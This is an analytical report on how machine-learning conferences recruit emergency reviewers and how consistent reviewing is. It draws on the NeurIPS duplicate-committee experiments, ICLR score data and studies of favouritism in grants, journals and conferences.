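Conferences accept, and sometimes encourage, recruiting emergency reviewers through personal networks. One of the two ways ACL Rolling Review lists to find an emergency reviewer is to use "someone in your network" who has verbally agreed to help. If this person is not yet a reviewer in OpenReview, the area chair can add them without asking anyone. Although ACL Rolling Review is among the strictest conferences about outsiders before reviewing starts, it is among the most relaxed once reviews are late.

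For 2026, NeurIPS also relies on area chairs to find replacement reviewers, with help from their senior area chairs. It says that anyone from outside should receive a formal invitation through OpenReview. An email that NeurIPS apparently sent to area chairs in 2025, less than a day before reviews were due, gives more detailed instructions. The only public copy seems to be an unofficial one posted by a user called root in *NeurIPS 2025*, a thread on the CSPaper forum. Root described it as an exact transcription and credited the email to someone named George Lee.

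The email encourages area chairs to choose from the existing reviewers, preferably ones with few papers. It says they are "welcome to leverage your contacts who are currently NeurIPS reviewers", or may invite external reviewers if a paper needs their expertise, with the senior area chair's approval. It is not entirely clear whether choosing contacts already in the pool also requires approval. Probably only inviting outsiders does, since the email later describes the senior area chair as the person who invites them.

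The email is probably genuine. In NeurIPS's *2025 Area Chair (AC) Guidelines*, the organisers said they were still working out how area chairs would get emergency reviewers and would tell them later, so a message like this one was expected. The *2025 Senior Area Chair (SAC) Guidelines* also told people to invite external reviewers through OpenReview, as the email does. But neither page mentions using contacts, so the forum post is the only evidence for that part.

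### Why late replacement leaves the most room for contacts

When software assigns reviewers, an area chair's friend competes with everyone else in the pool on affinity and bids. But the area chair picks emergency reviewers directly, usually after a private email, and needs only someone competent who will say yes. ICML even lets the area chair include information about the submission in that email.

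An area chair looking for a replacement reviewer may already know what the other reviewers think, which nobody knows when the software makes the match. ICML and CVPR both tell area chairs to read reviews as they come in. An area chair who wanted a paper accepted could see that it needed one more favourable review and choose someone likely to write it.

CVPR and ICLR let area chairs add a reviewer when a review is missing, and also when another opinion would make them more confident in their recommendation. The second reason is sensible if, say, the existing reviewers all admit that they could not follow a proof, but it also allows an area chair to add a reviewer after reading the other reviews.

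An area chair who wants to help a paper may not need a friendly reviewer, since the area chair writes the recommendation. But a friendly review would make the recommendation look less like one person's opinion, so the area chair would have less to justify to the senior area chair.

### Which checks still apply?

The conflict-of-interest check still applies to late reviewers. According to the email that root posted, an outsider must create an OpenReview profile, and the system checks it for conflicts before assigning the paper. Until then, the area chair should mention only the paper's general subject. As with any other reviewer, the check covers ties to the authors but not to the area chair.

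Senior area chairs provide a second check. ICML and NeurIPS require their involvement when an area chair wants a reviewer from outside the pool. In 2025, NeurIPS also asked them to look for conflicts that the system had missed, since area chairs cannot see who the authors are. Each senior area chair oversees about ten area chairs, so they can't examine every replacement closely. In 2024, Mao wanted to discuss one or two papers with the senior area chairs, but the discussions never happened and Mao's decisions became final.

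Some rules make it harder to remove an unwelcome reviewer under the pretext of replacing them. ACL Rolling Review tells area chairs to leave an unresponsive reviewer on the paper when they add a new one, and the NeurIPS email discourages removals and caps reviews at five per paper. ACL Rolling Review does this because it uses missing reviews to identify unreliable people, but the rule also allows a late review to count.

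Limits on reviewer workload are weaker. ICML asks area chairs not to invite reviewers who already have a full load, but OpenReview does not block these invitations. ICML also keeps a pool of emergency reviewers who have room for another paper, which gives area chairs an alternative to their own contacts.

Checks on the quality of emergency reviews may be weaker too. In 2025 NeurIPS gave area chairs a button for flagging inadequate reviews, but asked them by email not to use it on emergency reviewers unless the review was "absolutely irresponsible". It is fair to be lenient with someone doing a favour at short notice, but this means that the reviewers whom area chairs are most likely to have picked personally face the least scrutiny.

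### How many reviewers do area chairs pick themselves?

No published figure seems to exist for the share of reviews at any of these conferences that come from manual changes or emergency recruitment. Xu and colleagues come closest, with a chart of reviewers' confidence at NeurIPS 2024 that has a separate category for reviewer-paper pairs that area chairs adjusted by hand, but they do not state how many there were. The NeurIPS chairs' account of 2025 gives no number either. At ACL Rolling Review, even the area chair may not know which of a paper's reviewers were emergency replacements without asking, because OpenReview does not display this.

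Such a count would have to distinguish emergency-pool reviewers from those an area chair approached personally, since only the second group depends on the area chair's contacts. For now, it is unclear whether hand-picked reviewers write one review in fifty or one in five.

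## How consistent are reviewers' scores?

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS tested how consistent its decisions were by having two separate committees judge the same papers. Both times the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, and each rejected about half of what the other accepted. An area chair's choice of reviewers may therefore affect whether a paper is accepted.

### Two committees, one paper

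Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as program chairs of NIPS 2014. They randomly picked 170 of the 1,678 submissions and randomly divided the reviewers into two groups. They split the area chairs by hand so that both groups covered the whole field. Each group reviewed the papers independently, and the papers' authors replied to each group separately. Four papers dropped out, and *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the results for the other 166.

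The program chairs of NeurIPS 2021 ran a larger version, described in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023). They picked 10% of submissions at random, assigned each one two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, and divided these people at random between two copies of the paper. The committees did not know a second copy existed. In 2014 the area chairs, but not the reviewers, had known which papers were duplicates. The 2021 results cover the 882 duplicated papers still under review when authors first saw their reviews.

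| | NIPS 2014 | NeurIPS 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated papers | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by only one (split decisions) | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Accepted by neither | 101 | 580 |
| Split decisions expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| The same share expected by chance | 75% | 77% |

The chance figures are for committees that accept papers by lottery at about the same rate as the real ones. In 2021 the average acceptance rate for the duplicated papers was 22.7%. Two committees choosing by lottery at that rate would disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 of the papers, or 35.1%. The real committees disagreed on 23.0%, about a third less.

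The 2014 experiment was small, and Cortes and Lawrence estimate that a second committee would accept between 38% and 64% of the papers the first accepted. That range is too wide to show whether reviewing got somewhat better or worse by 2021. Beygelzimer and colleagues found no obvious change, although annual submissions had grown more than fivefold.

The 2021 experiment had its own flaw, because some authors saw that one copy had better reviews and mostly defended that one. For 50 papers, they commented only on the copy with the higher average score. This could have made the two decisions differ, but NeurIPS accepted only two of those 50 papers, so they can't explain many of the 203 splits.

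### Why a quarter and a half are the same result

Disagreement on 23% of papers sounds tolerable, while replacing half of the conference sounds alarming. Both figures describe the same 203 papers.

In 2021 one committee accepted 206 papers and the other accepted 195, a total of 401 acceptances. Both committees accepted 99 papers, which account for 198 of those acceptances. The remaining 203 acceptances (50.6%) were for papers that the other committee rejected. These papers made up 23.0% of the 882 papers in total.

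Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, gives the general relation. If $d$ is the share of papers with split decisions and $a$ is the average acceptance rate, then

$$\text{share of the accepted list that changes} = \frac{d}{2a}$$

With $d = 0.23$ and $a = 0.227$, this comes to about a half. The first figure looks better because the conference rejects most papers, and the committees agreed on many of the rejections. Authors had also withdrawn 118 of the 882 papers, and the committees could not split on those. Huang therefore prefers to leave them out, which raises the split rate to 26.6% without changing the share of the accepted list.

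In 2021, a paper that one committee rejected had a 14.9% chance of being accepted by the other. The committees agreed least about which papers were the very best. One committee picked 29 of the duplicated papers for talks or special mention and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

### Do high scores predict influence?

Two committees could agree and still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that committees would be perfectly consistent if they accepted the papers with the most references. So in 2021 the two researchers checked whether the 2014 scores had predicted how often other researchers later cited the papers.

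Among the 414 accepted papers, Cortes and Lawrence found essentially no relationship between a paper's average score and its citations. The correlation was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They measured citations on a logarithmic scale so that a few famous papers would not dominate. They also traced 680 of the rejected papers, for which the correlation was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

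They conclude that reviewers were better at spotting weak papers than at ranking strong ones. That seems fair, though citations are a rough measure of influence and a worse one of correctness. Accepted papers also cover a fairly narrow range of scores, which makes any correlation harder to find. NIPS had separately asked reviewers whether a paper might have a major impact, and those answers correlated slightly better with citations, at 0.16.

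The weak link between review scores and later citations makes favouritism harder to establish afterwards. An accepted paper with one suspiciously generous review may attract few citations, but so do many accepted papers that received high scores from strangers.

### Agreement at recent conferences

The two NeurIPS experiments are still the only direct measurements of this kind at a large machine-learning conference. Newer figures come from comparing the scores that different reviewers gave the same paper, mostly at ICLR, which publishes them.

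In *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) studied the scores reviewers gave before discussion. They fitted a statistical model to each year's scores and estimated the correlation between two reviewers' opinions of the same paper. They then simulated a conference that accepts the top 32% of papers by average score, and ran it again with new reviewers.

| ICLR | Papers with scores | Correlation between two reviewers | Accepted papers that a rerun would accept again |
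|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,833 | 0.27 | 56% |
| 2024 | 6,954 | 0.23 | 54% |
| 2025 | 11,423 | 0.22 | 54% |
| 2026 | 18,791 | 0.20 | 52% |
| 2027 | 40,458 | 0.19 | 47% |

Scores up to 2025 don't support the obvious explanation that conferences now rely on careless or inexperienced reviewers. Reviewers of the same paper differed slightly less in 2025 than in 2023. Papers had become harder to tell apart by score, because fewer received clearly high scores and more clustered around the acceptance threshold. Arbuzov and colleagues can't say whether the papers themselves were more alike or reviewers had become reluctant to give top marks. Most of the drop in the last column between 2026 and 2027 comes from a coarser rating scale and fewer reviews per paper.

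Huang used ICLR's final scores from 2017 to 2025 to simulate how often decisions would be split. The estimated share was 20–25%, with no clear trend over the years. This is probably too low. When Huang tested the method against the NeurIPS 2021 experiment, assuming four reviewers per paper, it predicted 21.9%, but the real figure was 26.6%.

The two studies differ partly because reviewers change their scores after reading the authors' replies and one another's reviews. Among ICLR 2025 papers that authors did not withdraw, the correlation between two reviewers' recorded scores rose from 0.15 before this stage to 0.33 after it. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) finds that a reviewer's initial score and the other reviewers' scores best predict how that reviewer's score will change.

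Reviewers can converge on the wrong score. In the NeurIPS 2021 experiment, discussion barely raised the correlation between the two committees' average scores, from 0.575 to 0.586.

### Why reviewers disagree

Some reviewers are simply harsher than others, and this turns out to explain rather little. Cortes and Lawrence split each 2014 score into parts:

$$y_{i,j} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{i,j}$$

Here $y_{i,j}$ is the score that reviewer $j$ gave paper $i$, $f_i$ is the quality that all the paper's reviewers see in it, $b_j$ is how generous reviewer $j$ is in general, and $\epsilon_{i,j}$ is reviewer $j$'s own opinion of this paper. The estimated variances of the three terms were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so general harshness or generosity accounted for about 9% of the variation. After the organisers corrected for this, half of the remaining variation was individual opinion.

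*Paper Quality Assessment based on Individual Wisdom Metrics from Open Peer Review* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a smaller conference, Cognitive Computational Neuroscience 2023. The correlation between two reviewers' scores was 0.16, and none of the usual adjustments for how reviewers use the scale raised it above 0.19.

"Individual opinion" includes how each reviewer weighs originality, clarity, rigour and significance in the overall score, so reviewers can agree about a paper's strengths and still score it differently. A theorist, for example, may accept thin experiments that an engineer would consider grounds for rejection. The term also includes mistakes and carelessness, and it would include leniency towards a friend, since that too is an opinion of one paper that the other reviewers do not share.

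Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the area chairs and senior area chairs of the split papers what had happened, and got answers about 99 of the 203. In 48% of the responses, the chairs said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. Some committees had disagreed about how much a contribution mattered. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work.

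Reviewers' scores are more consistent when the reviewers have more expertise. *Paper Quality Assessment* reports that at ICLR 2023 the correlation between reviewers rose from 0.24 among those who rated their confidence at 2 out of 5 to 0.49 among those who rated it at 5, though only 10% of reviewers were that confident. Arbuzov and colleagues used broader groups and found a smaller gap. In 2025 the correlation was 0.20 for two reviewers with confidence of 4 or 5, and 0.16 for two with less. This gives some support to area chairs who look for a specialist they trust, although confidence is self-reported and may partly reflect how clearly the paper is written.

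Effort is harder to measure, but late reviews may reflect less of it. In 2014, reviews that arrived after the deadline were shorter and less confident, and they gave higher scores. Some came from reviewers the organisers had chased, and others from people who received the paper late. So if emergency reviewers give higher scores than other reviewers, haste could be the reason, even when the area chair picked a friend.

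None of these causes requires a personal tie, so inconsistent scores alone are not a sign of favouritism. But the duplication experiments don't rule it out either. If an author had a friend on only one committee, the resulting disagreement would have looked like any other. If both committees favoured the same well-known laboratory, they would have agreed on its papers, and the comparison would not have revealed the bias.

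### A bias that needs no personal tie

In *Prior and Prejudice*, Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020) tested whether reviewers judge a paper more harshly if they think another conference has already rejected it. The participants were the students whom Stelmakh and colleagues had recruited to write trial reviews for ICML 2020, and they did not know they were in this second experiment.

Each of the 19 papers had a short author checklist on its first page. For a random half of the students, the checklist included a statement that NeurIPS 2019 had rejected the paper. The other half saw the same paper without the statement. The analysis covers 133 reviews, 65 with the statement and 68 without.

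Students who saw the statement scored the papers 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 1.30. They marked down originality the least and technical quality the most. Their stated confidence did not change.

The two groups read the same papers, so paper quality can't explain the difference. The main limitation is that all the reviewers were beginners, and experienced reviewers may react differently. The interval is also wide enough that the true effect could be fairly small.

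The result shows that something other than the paper can change a score, even when the reviewer has no connection with the authors and nothing to gain. Adding more reviewers would not average out this bias as it would ordinary noise, because the bias pushes every reviewer who knows about the rejection in the same direction. It also makes it harder to infer favouritism from scores, since a paper by unknown authors might do badly because reviewers remember an earlier rejection.

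*Experiments with the ICML 2020 peer-review process* (Stelmakh, 2020) describes a test of whether the first reviewer to speak sways the discussion. For about 1,500 papers, the organisers randomly chose whether to ask the most positive or the most negative reviewer to start. Acceptance rates did not differ significantly between the two groups, so a friendly reviewer probably does little to help a paper get accepted just by speaking first.

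### What one favourable review can do

Suppose a paper receives 5, 5, 6 and 5 on the scale that ICLR used from 2023 to 2025. This scale allowed only the scores 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10. Reviewers gave a 5 to a paper that fell just short of acceptance, a 6 to one that just deserved it, and an 8 to one they clearly wanted accepted. The paper's average is

$$\frac{5+5+6+5}{4} = 5.25$$

If the last reviewer gives it an 8 instead, the average becomes

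$$\frac{5+5+6+8}{4} = 6.0$$

At ICLR 2025 the median paper had an average score of 4.75 in the first round, and 13% of papers averaged 6 or more. One reviewer has therefore moved this paper from slightly above the middle to roughly the top eighth. For comparison, Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 statistics* gives an average score of 6.23 for ICLR 2025 posters, which made up most of the accepted papers.

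Huang's model of ICLR decisions gives a rough estimate of how much this difference affects acceptance. It predicts acceptance from a paper's average final score, with a small penalty when reviewers disagree. Under the model, the odds of acceptance are about 11 times as high with the second set of scores as with the first. A paper with an 8% chance of acceptance under the first set would have about a 50% chance under the second.

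That probably overstates how much an 8 from a friendly reviewer helps. Papers with higher average scores usually are better, and the model can't separate the effect of the score from the effect of the paper's quality. An area chair who reads the reviews may also notice that the 8 is poorly justified. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) finds that disagreement among reviewers generally lowers a borderline paper's chances, though a few positive reviews sometimes rescue a low-scoring one. Many papers are also too strong or too weak for one review to matter. *When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which colluding reviewers gave their allies' papers the top score. The boost changed the decision for about 31% of those papers.

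For papers near the acceptance threshold, though, a single point can matter. Stelmakh and colleagues cite figures from ICML 2012, which used a four-point scale. Papers averaging 2.67 were six times as likely to be accepted as papers averaging 2.33. With three reviewers, that gap amounts to one reviewer scoring the paper one point higher.

The 8 would not look odd to anyone checking the scores. *DeepInstructor* (2026) finds a gap of at least four points between the highest and lowest scores for 52% of papers, on the even-numbered scale that ICLR adopted for 2026. The gap in the example is three. Arbuzov and colleagues counted ICLR 2025 papers with one review at least two steps on the scale above all the others. They found this on 9.9% of papers, and their model of independent, honest noise predicted 9.6%. The 8 in the example would not count, because it is only one step above the 6.

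In 2024 the count was 0.7 percentage points above the prediction, or about 50 papers, and in 2023 it was 1.3 points below. This close match is mild evidence against very widespread inflated scores, but a few dozen inflated scores could easily go undetected.

Later stages of reviewing do little to correct an unusually high score. Among ICLR 2025 papers that authors did not withdraw, reviewers who scored a paper more than 2.5 points below the average of the other reviewers raised their scores about half the time. Reviewers who scored at least that far above the others, like the one who gave the 8 in the example, lowered their scores only about one time in twenty.

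## Do personal ties change reviewers' judgements?

Studies of grants and journals have repeatedly found that reviewers favour people they have professional ties with, even after allowing for the quality of the work. The effects are mostly modest, and in nearly all of these studies the reviewers could see the authors' names. The size of the effect at machine-learning conferences, which hide authors' names from reviewers, is much less clear.

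Connected authors can score well for good reasons. They may do better work, and a reviewer who knows them may understand that work better than a stranger would. A convincing study therefore has to compare connected and unconnected authors whose work is about equally good. To find out whether a tie also gives the reviewer useful knowledge, it has to check whether the judgements of reviewers with ties turned out to be right more often than those of reviewers without ties.

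### Swedish medical fellowships

The best-known study is *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (Wennerås and Wold, 1997). In 1995, 114 people applied to the Swedish Medical Research Council for 20 postdoctoral fellowships, and committees of five reviewers scored each applicant's competence from 0 to 4. The council refused to release the scores until a court ruled they were official documents. Wennerås and Wold then compared the scores with each applicant's publications, sex, field and ties to the committee.

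Applicants affiliated with a committee member scored 0.22 points higher than applicants of the same sex with equally strong publication records. Record strength was measured in impact points, the sum of the impact factors of the journals an applicant had published in. The average applicant had 40 impact points, and an unaffiliated applicant needed 67 more than an affiliated one to get the same score (95% confidence interval 29 to 105). Affiliated applicants also had stronger records on average, so part of their overall lead was deserved.

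The council did not let reviewers score applicants they were affiliated with, so the extra 0.22 points came from the other committee members. Conference conflict-of-interest rules also work by removing the person with the tie, so they may not prevent this kind of bias either. But the Swedish reviewers knew who the applicants were, and the council noted any affiliation on the evaluation form. Double-blind reviewers are not supposed to know either of these things.

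Only about 14 of the applicants had a tie, and impact factors are a crude measure of competence. Later work makes it less likely that the result was a fluke. *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues, 2018) reports that Sandström and Hällsten found a 15% bonus for later applicants to the same competition who shared an affiliation with a reviewer. It also cites studies that found favouritism towards colleagues in Korean grant reviews and Italian academic promotions.

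### Former co-authors at PLOS ONE

Teplitskiy and colleagues studied reviews of finished papers, which makes their work more relevant to conferences. The journal *PLOS ONE* gave them the records of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted in 2011 and 2012. Its reviewers could see the authors' names. The researchers converted the reviewers' recommendations (reject, major revision, minor revision or accept) to scores from 1 to 4.

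The researchers then measured how close each reviewer was to the authors in the co-authorship network. Some reviewers had written a paper with one of the authors, others only had a co-author in common with them, and most were further away. The researchers compared first-round reviews of the same manuscript, which ruled out the possibility that closer reviewers simply received better papers.

| Reviewer's closest link to the authors | Score compared with a former co-author's |
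|---|---|
| Had a co-author in common | 0.14 lower |
| Anything more distant | 0.23 lower |

On average, each further step between a reviewer and the authors lowered the score by about 0.11 points. When the researchers did not compare reviewers of the same manuscript, the estimate was about 0.2 points, so roughly half of the apparent favouritism came from which reviewers got which papers. The remaining effect could still matter, since in the researchers' model former co-authors had a 7% chance of recommending rejection, compared with 20% for the most distant reviewers.

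Ties nevertheless explained less than 1% of the variation between reviewers of the same manuscript. Reviewers at *PLOS ONE* disagreed with each other as much as reviewers elsewhere.

Teplitskiy and colleagues doubt that most of this was nepotism. Reviewers for *PLOS ONE* judge only whether a paper is scientifically valid, and the journal accepted about 70% of submissions with almost no limit on space, so reviewers had little reason to do anyone a favour. Reviewers who shared a co-author with the authors were also more generous than those further away in the co-authorship network, though neither group had much to gain. The researchers think that people close together in the network belong to the same "school of thought", meaning that they agree about which methods and assumptions are sound.

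The second argument is weaker than the first. Two people with a co-author in common may well be friends, even if they have never written a paper together. *PLOS ONE* also let authors suggest reviewers at the time, and authors had suggested more than half of the former co-authors who reviewed their papers, presumably choosing those they expected to be sympathetic. The data therefore probably reflect both shared views and some personal goodwill, in unknown proportions.

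Double-blind review should reduce favours between friends, but it doesn't address shared views, because a reviewer can like a paper's approach without knowing who wrote it. Removing close collaborators won't solve this problem either, so Teplitskiy and colleagues recommend choosing reviewers from different professional networks.

However, *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) cites a blinded experiment in which reviewers whose expertise was closer to the applicant's gave harsher evaluations. This doesn't contradict the *PLOS ONE* result, because two researchers can work on the same problem and disagree about how to solve it. But it means that closeness in subject is a poor stand-in for a personal tie.

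### Do editors use what they know about their colleagues?

Journal editors are the nearest equivalent of area chairs. Brogaard, Engelberg and Parsons (2014), in *Networks and productivity*, studied over 50,000 articles in 30 economics and finance journals. They compared how many articles each university published per year in a given journal when one of its staff edited that journal and when none did.

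Brogaard and colleagues found that universities published about twice as many articles in a journal while one of their own people was editor, after allowing for changes in the university's overall output, the size of the journal and the university's usual success there. The increase began when the editor took over and mostly disappeared in the year after the editor left. Articles by the editor's colleagues also received more citations than others in the same journal, by roughly 10–20% in the 2012 draft of the paper. The researchers concluded that editors used what they knew about their colleagues to find good papers that other editors would have missed.

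Ductor and Visser (2022), in *Network Effects or Rent Extraction?*, checked who had written the extra articles. In 106 economics journals between 1990 and 2011, board members had written or co-written 73% of the extra articles. In 28 of the 30 journals that Brogaard and colleagues had used, they had written or co-written essentially all of them. Articles by board members' colleagues without a board member as co-author increased by only about 11% in the larger sample.

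The new citation evidence is also less favourable to editors. Board members' single-authored articles received about 23% fewer citations if they appeared while the author was on that journal's board. Citations to their colleagues' articles did not change significantly. Ductor and Visser therefore found no sign that editors were discovering good work by colleagues that others had overlooked, or lowering their standards for colleagues.

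This seriously weakens the best-known evidence that editors' ties improve their decisions, but it does not show that ties have no influence. In *Clubs and Networks in Economics*, Carrell, Figlio and Lusher used records from the *Journal of Human Resources* and found that authors' connections to editors and to reviewers both had a large influence on decisions.

### Bias and expertise at the NIH

A study of reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research, provides better evidence that closeness can help. Danielle Li's *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017) finds that these reviewers were biased towards work near their own but also better at judging it.

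According to an earlier draft from 2013, Li linked almost 100,000 grant applications to the committees that evaluated them, and counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. But good researchers get cited more, so simply comparing related and unrelated applicants would not separate bias from quality.

Li avoided this problem by using the distinction between permanent and temporary members of NIH committees. The two groups had similar scientific qualifications, but the permanent members had more influence. Suppose two applicants have each been cited by four committee members. Three of the four who cited the first applicant are permanent, but only one of the four who cited the second is. The applicants are probably about equally well regarded, but the committee members from the first applicant's area have more influence.

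In the draft, each additional permanent member who was related to the applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as improving the application by a quarter of a standard deviation. Teplitskiy and colleagues report the figure in the published version as 2.2%.

To see whether related reviewers also knew more, Li needed to measure the quality of every application, including rejected ones. Researchers often apply for these grants with nearly finished work, so Li counted citations to papers that applicants published on the same topic soon afterwards. Committees with closely related reviewers were better at picking out applications whose work other researchers later cited.

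The benefit of including closely linked reviewers slightly outweighed their bias. *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), the American Economic Association's summary of Li's paper, says that excluding them would have lowered the average quality of funded projects by around 3%.

This is a good argument for letting specialists review work in their own area, but a weaker one for letting area chairs choose people they know. A reviewer can cite someone's work for years without meeting them. Software can also find specialists through affinity scores, so choosing a friend helps only if the friend knows something that an equally qualified stranger does not.

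Private knowledge should also be less useful for papers than for grants. A grant committee has to predict whether a project will succeed, and it may help to know how the applicant works. A paper is supposed to contain everything needed to judge it, though a reviewer close to the authors might still know that other groups had tried the method and failed, or that an odd-looking assumption is standard in the subfield. None of these studies shows how often that happens.

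### What happens when reviewers see the names?

*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes an experiment on the effect of authors' names at the ACM International Conference on Web Search and Data Mining. The organisers randomly divided the reviewers into two groups, only one of which could see authors' names and affiliations, and gave each of 500 papers two reviewers from each group.

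The researchers estimated each paper's quality from the blind reviewers' opinions. They then tested whether reviewers who could see authors' names were more likely to recommend papers with certain kinds of authors than this estimate would predict.

| Who wrote the paper | Odds of a positive review, multiplied by | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Someone at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo! or Facebook | 2.10 | 1.31–3.35 |
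| A famous author | 1.63 | 1.05–2.53 |
| Someone at a top-50 university | 1.58 | 1.09–2.29 |
| Mostly people from the reviewer's own country | 1.15 | 0.71–1.86 |

For a paper with a 30% chance of a positive review, a famous author would raise the chance to about 41%, and an author at one of the four companies to about 47%.

These figures may be somewhat too high. Each paper had two blind reviewers, whose scores had a correlation of 0.38, so their average was only a rough guide to quality. If famous authors' papers were better in ways that the blind reviewers missed, part of that difference would look like bias.

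The reviewers who saw names also bid on fewer papers, about 20 each compared with 25 for the blind group, and leaned slightly towards papers from the top universities and companies. Some of the generosity may therefore have come from reviewers who picked a paper because they already admired its authors.

Tomkins and colleagues did not measure personal ties. But each author they classed as famous had at least three earlier papers at the same conference and at least 100 publications overall, and so probably knew many of the reviewers. The experiment therefore can't separate admiration for a well-known name from goodwill towards an acquaintance. Being from the same country as the reviewer is an even rougher sign of acquaintance, and it made no clear difference.

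### Recognising authors through preprints

At a double-blind conference, a reviewer can favour a well-known author only after working out who wrote the paper. Preprints often make this easy. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Pays for Open Review?* that 38% of the ICLR 2026 papers that reached a decision had appeared on arXiv, the main preprint server, before reviewing began.

Zhao and colleagues used this to test whether reputation affected reviews. They sorted authors' institutions into ten tiers of prestige, using a ranking for universities and a language model for companies. They then compared papers that were public before reviewing with papers that became public only after the decisions or never did. If reviewers favoured prestigious authors they recognised, prestige should have made more difference to the first group.

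Personal ties changed reviewers' judgements slightly. The table gives the estimated gap in average rating between the top and bottom tiers, on ICLR's 0-to-10 scale.

| Whose institution counts | No preprint before decisions | Preprint before review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author's | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| Most prestigious author's | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| Average of all authors | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.19 |

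The first difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.31). The second is borderline (p = 0.04) and the third is clearer (p = 0.008). In every row, most of the gap was there even without a preprint. The most likely reason is that prestigious institutions submit better papers on average, though some reviewers may have recognised the authors in other ways or shared their tastes.

Zhao and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper bound because authors who post early tend to come from higher-ranked institutions. A laboratory might also post its strongest papers first. But their method can't detect whether a reviewer had seen the preprint. If only one in four reviewers of these papers recognised the authors, an average difference of 0.19 would mean a difference of almost 0.8 among those who did. So the result puts an upper limit on how much posting a preprint helps prestigious authors on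 average, but not on how much recognition affects an individual reviewer.

According to Zhao and colleagues, an earlier study of five years of ICLR, *Estimating the causal effect of early arxiving on paper acceptance* (2023), also found only a small average effect of early posting on acceptance, which was about the same for high- and low-reputation authors.

Zhao and colleagues also asked five language models to review 600 ICLR papers while varying only the description of the author. Four gave ratings 0.2 to 0.6 points higher when the author was described as a famous senior researcher instead of a little-known one. Differences in paper quality can't explain this gap, but the experiment tested language models rather than human reviewers.

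### Would a reviewer recognise a friend's paper?

These ICLR studies are about reputation, which is visible to everyone who finds the preprint. A personal tie involves only a few of a paper's possible reviewers, so it could greatly change their ratings while barely changing the average. If friends of the authors wrote 2% of reviews and each added two points, the average rating would rise by only 0.04.

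Friends are also the people most likely to recognise an anonymous paper. They may have read a draft, heard a talk or discussed the idea over lunch, even if no preprint was posted. Even software can often guess who wrote a blinded paper. Tomkins and colleagues cite work by Hill and Provost in which a program was right 40–50% of the time, and 80% of the time for authors with at least 100 earlier publications. Double-blind review therefore probably does more to stop reviewers favouring famous strangers than to stop them favouring friends.

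If goodwill explains part of the *PLOS ONE* effect, that part should appear at a double-blind conference only when the reviewer recognises the authors. The three-year co-authorship rules at NeurIPS would also exclude some of the closest reviewers, whereas Teplitskiy and colleagues counted co-authors from any time in a reviewer's career.

### What if the area chair knows the reviewer?

These studies look at authors' ties to reviewers, editors or committee members. None of them measures the effect of an area chair's tie to the reviewer they choose. A reviewer who is the area chair's close friend but has never met the authors would count as unconnected in all of them.

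The closest evidence is on appointments to editorial boards. Miniaci and Pezzoni (2020), in *Liens sociaux et comités éditoriaux en économie*, studied 17 leading economics journals from 1997 to 2009. Researchers with co-authorship links to the current editors were more likely to join the board, and this advantage was much smaller for more distant links. Present and former colleagues of an editor were also more likely to join, as were their protégés. This suggests that people in charge of reviewing tend to appoint people they know, much as the NIPS 2014 chairs did, but not that those people judge papers any differently.

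The tie could still matter. The *PLOS ONE* results fit the suspicion that area chairs who pick former collaborators get reviewers with tastes like their own. The results from the Swedish committees also suggest that people may go easy on someone with a tie to a colleague. An emergency reviewer who knows the area chair and guesses which decision the chair would like might do the same. But a reviewer who agreed as a personal favour may take more care than a stranger assigned by software.

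A conference could test this by finding two equally qualified replacement reviewers for a paper, one whom the area chair knows and one whom they do not, and choosing between them at random. A weaker test would compare existing replacements whom the area chair knew with those they did not. Comparing hand-picked reviewers with all the others would not settle the question, because area chairs often pick reviewers late and for papers that already have a problem.

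Such a study would also need to record what the area chair thought of each paper before choosing the reviewer. An area chair might choose a lenient friend for a paper they liked and a harsh one for a paper they disliked. The two effects could cancel out in the known reviewers' average score, even if both papers got the decision the area chair wanted.

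## What is favour-trading in reviewing, and what keeps it going?

Favour-trading means giving help or a good review while expecting something in return, whether or not anyone says so. There is no sharp line between it and ordinary professional kindness, and conference rules forbid only some of it. The table lists six kinds of favour, roughly from most to least innocent.

| Favour | Example | Do the rules forbid it? |
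|---|---|---|
| Asking a trusted expert | An area chair asks the one person they know who can check an unusual proof | No |
| Asking a friend for a late review | A former labmate gives up a weekend to replace a missing review, and the area chair feels they owe one | No |
| Going easy on a friend's paper | A reviewer recognises an old friend's work and gives it a 6 instead of a 5 | Yes, but it is very hard to prove |
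| Returning an invitation | A new program chair appoints an area chair who once invited them to speak at a workshop | Usually not |
| Lending one's name | A senior researcher becomes an author of a paper they did not work on, so that it qualifies for review | Yes |
| Exchanging reviews | Two authors agree to bid on each other's papers and give them high scores | Yes |

### Where the rules draw the line

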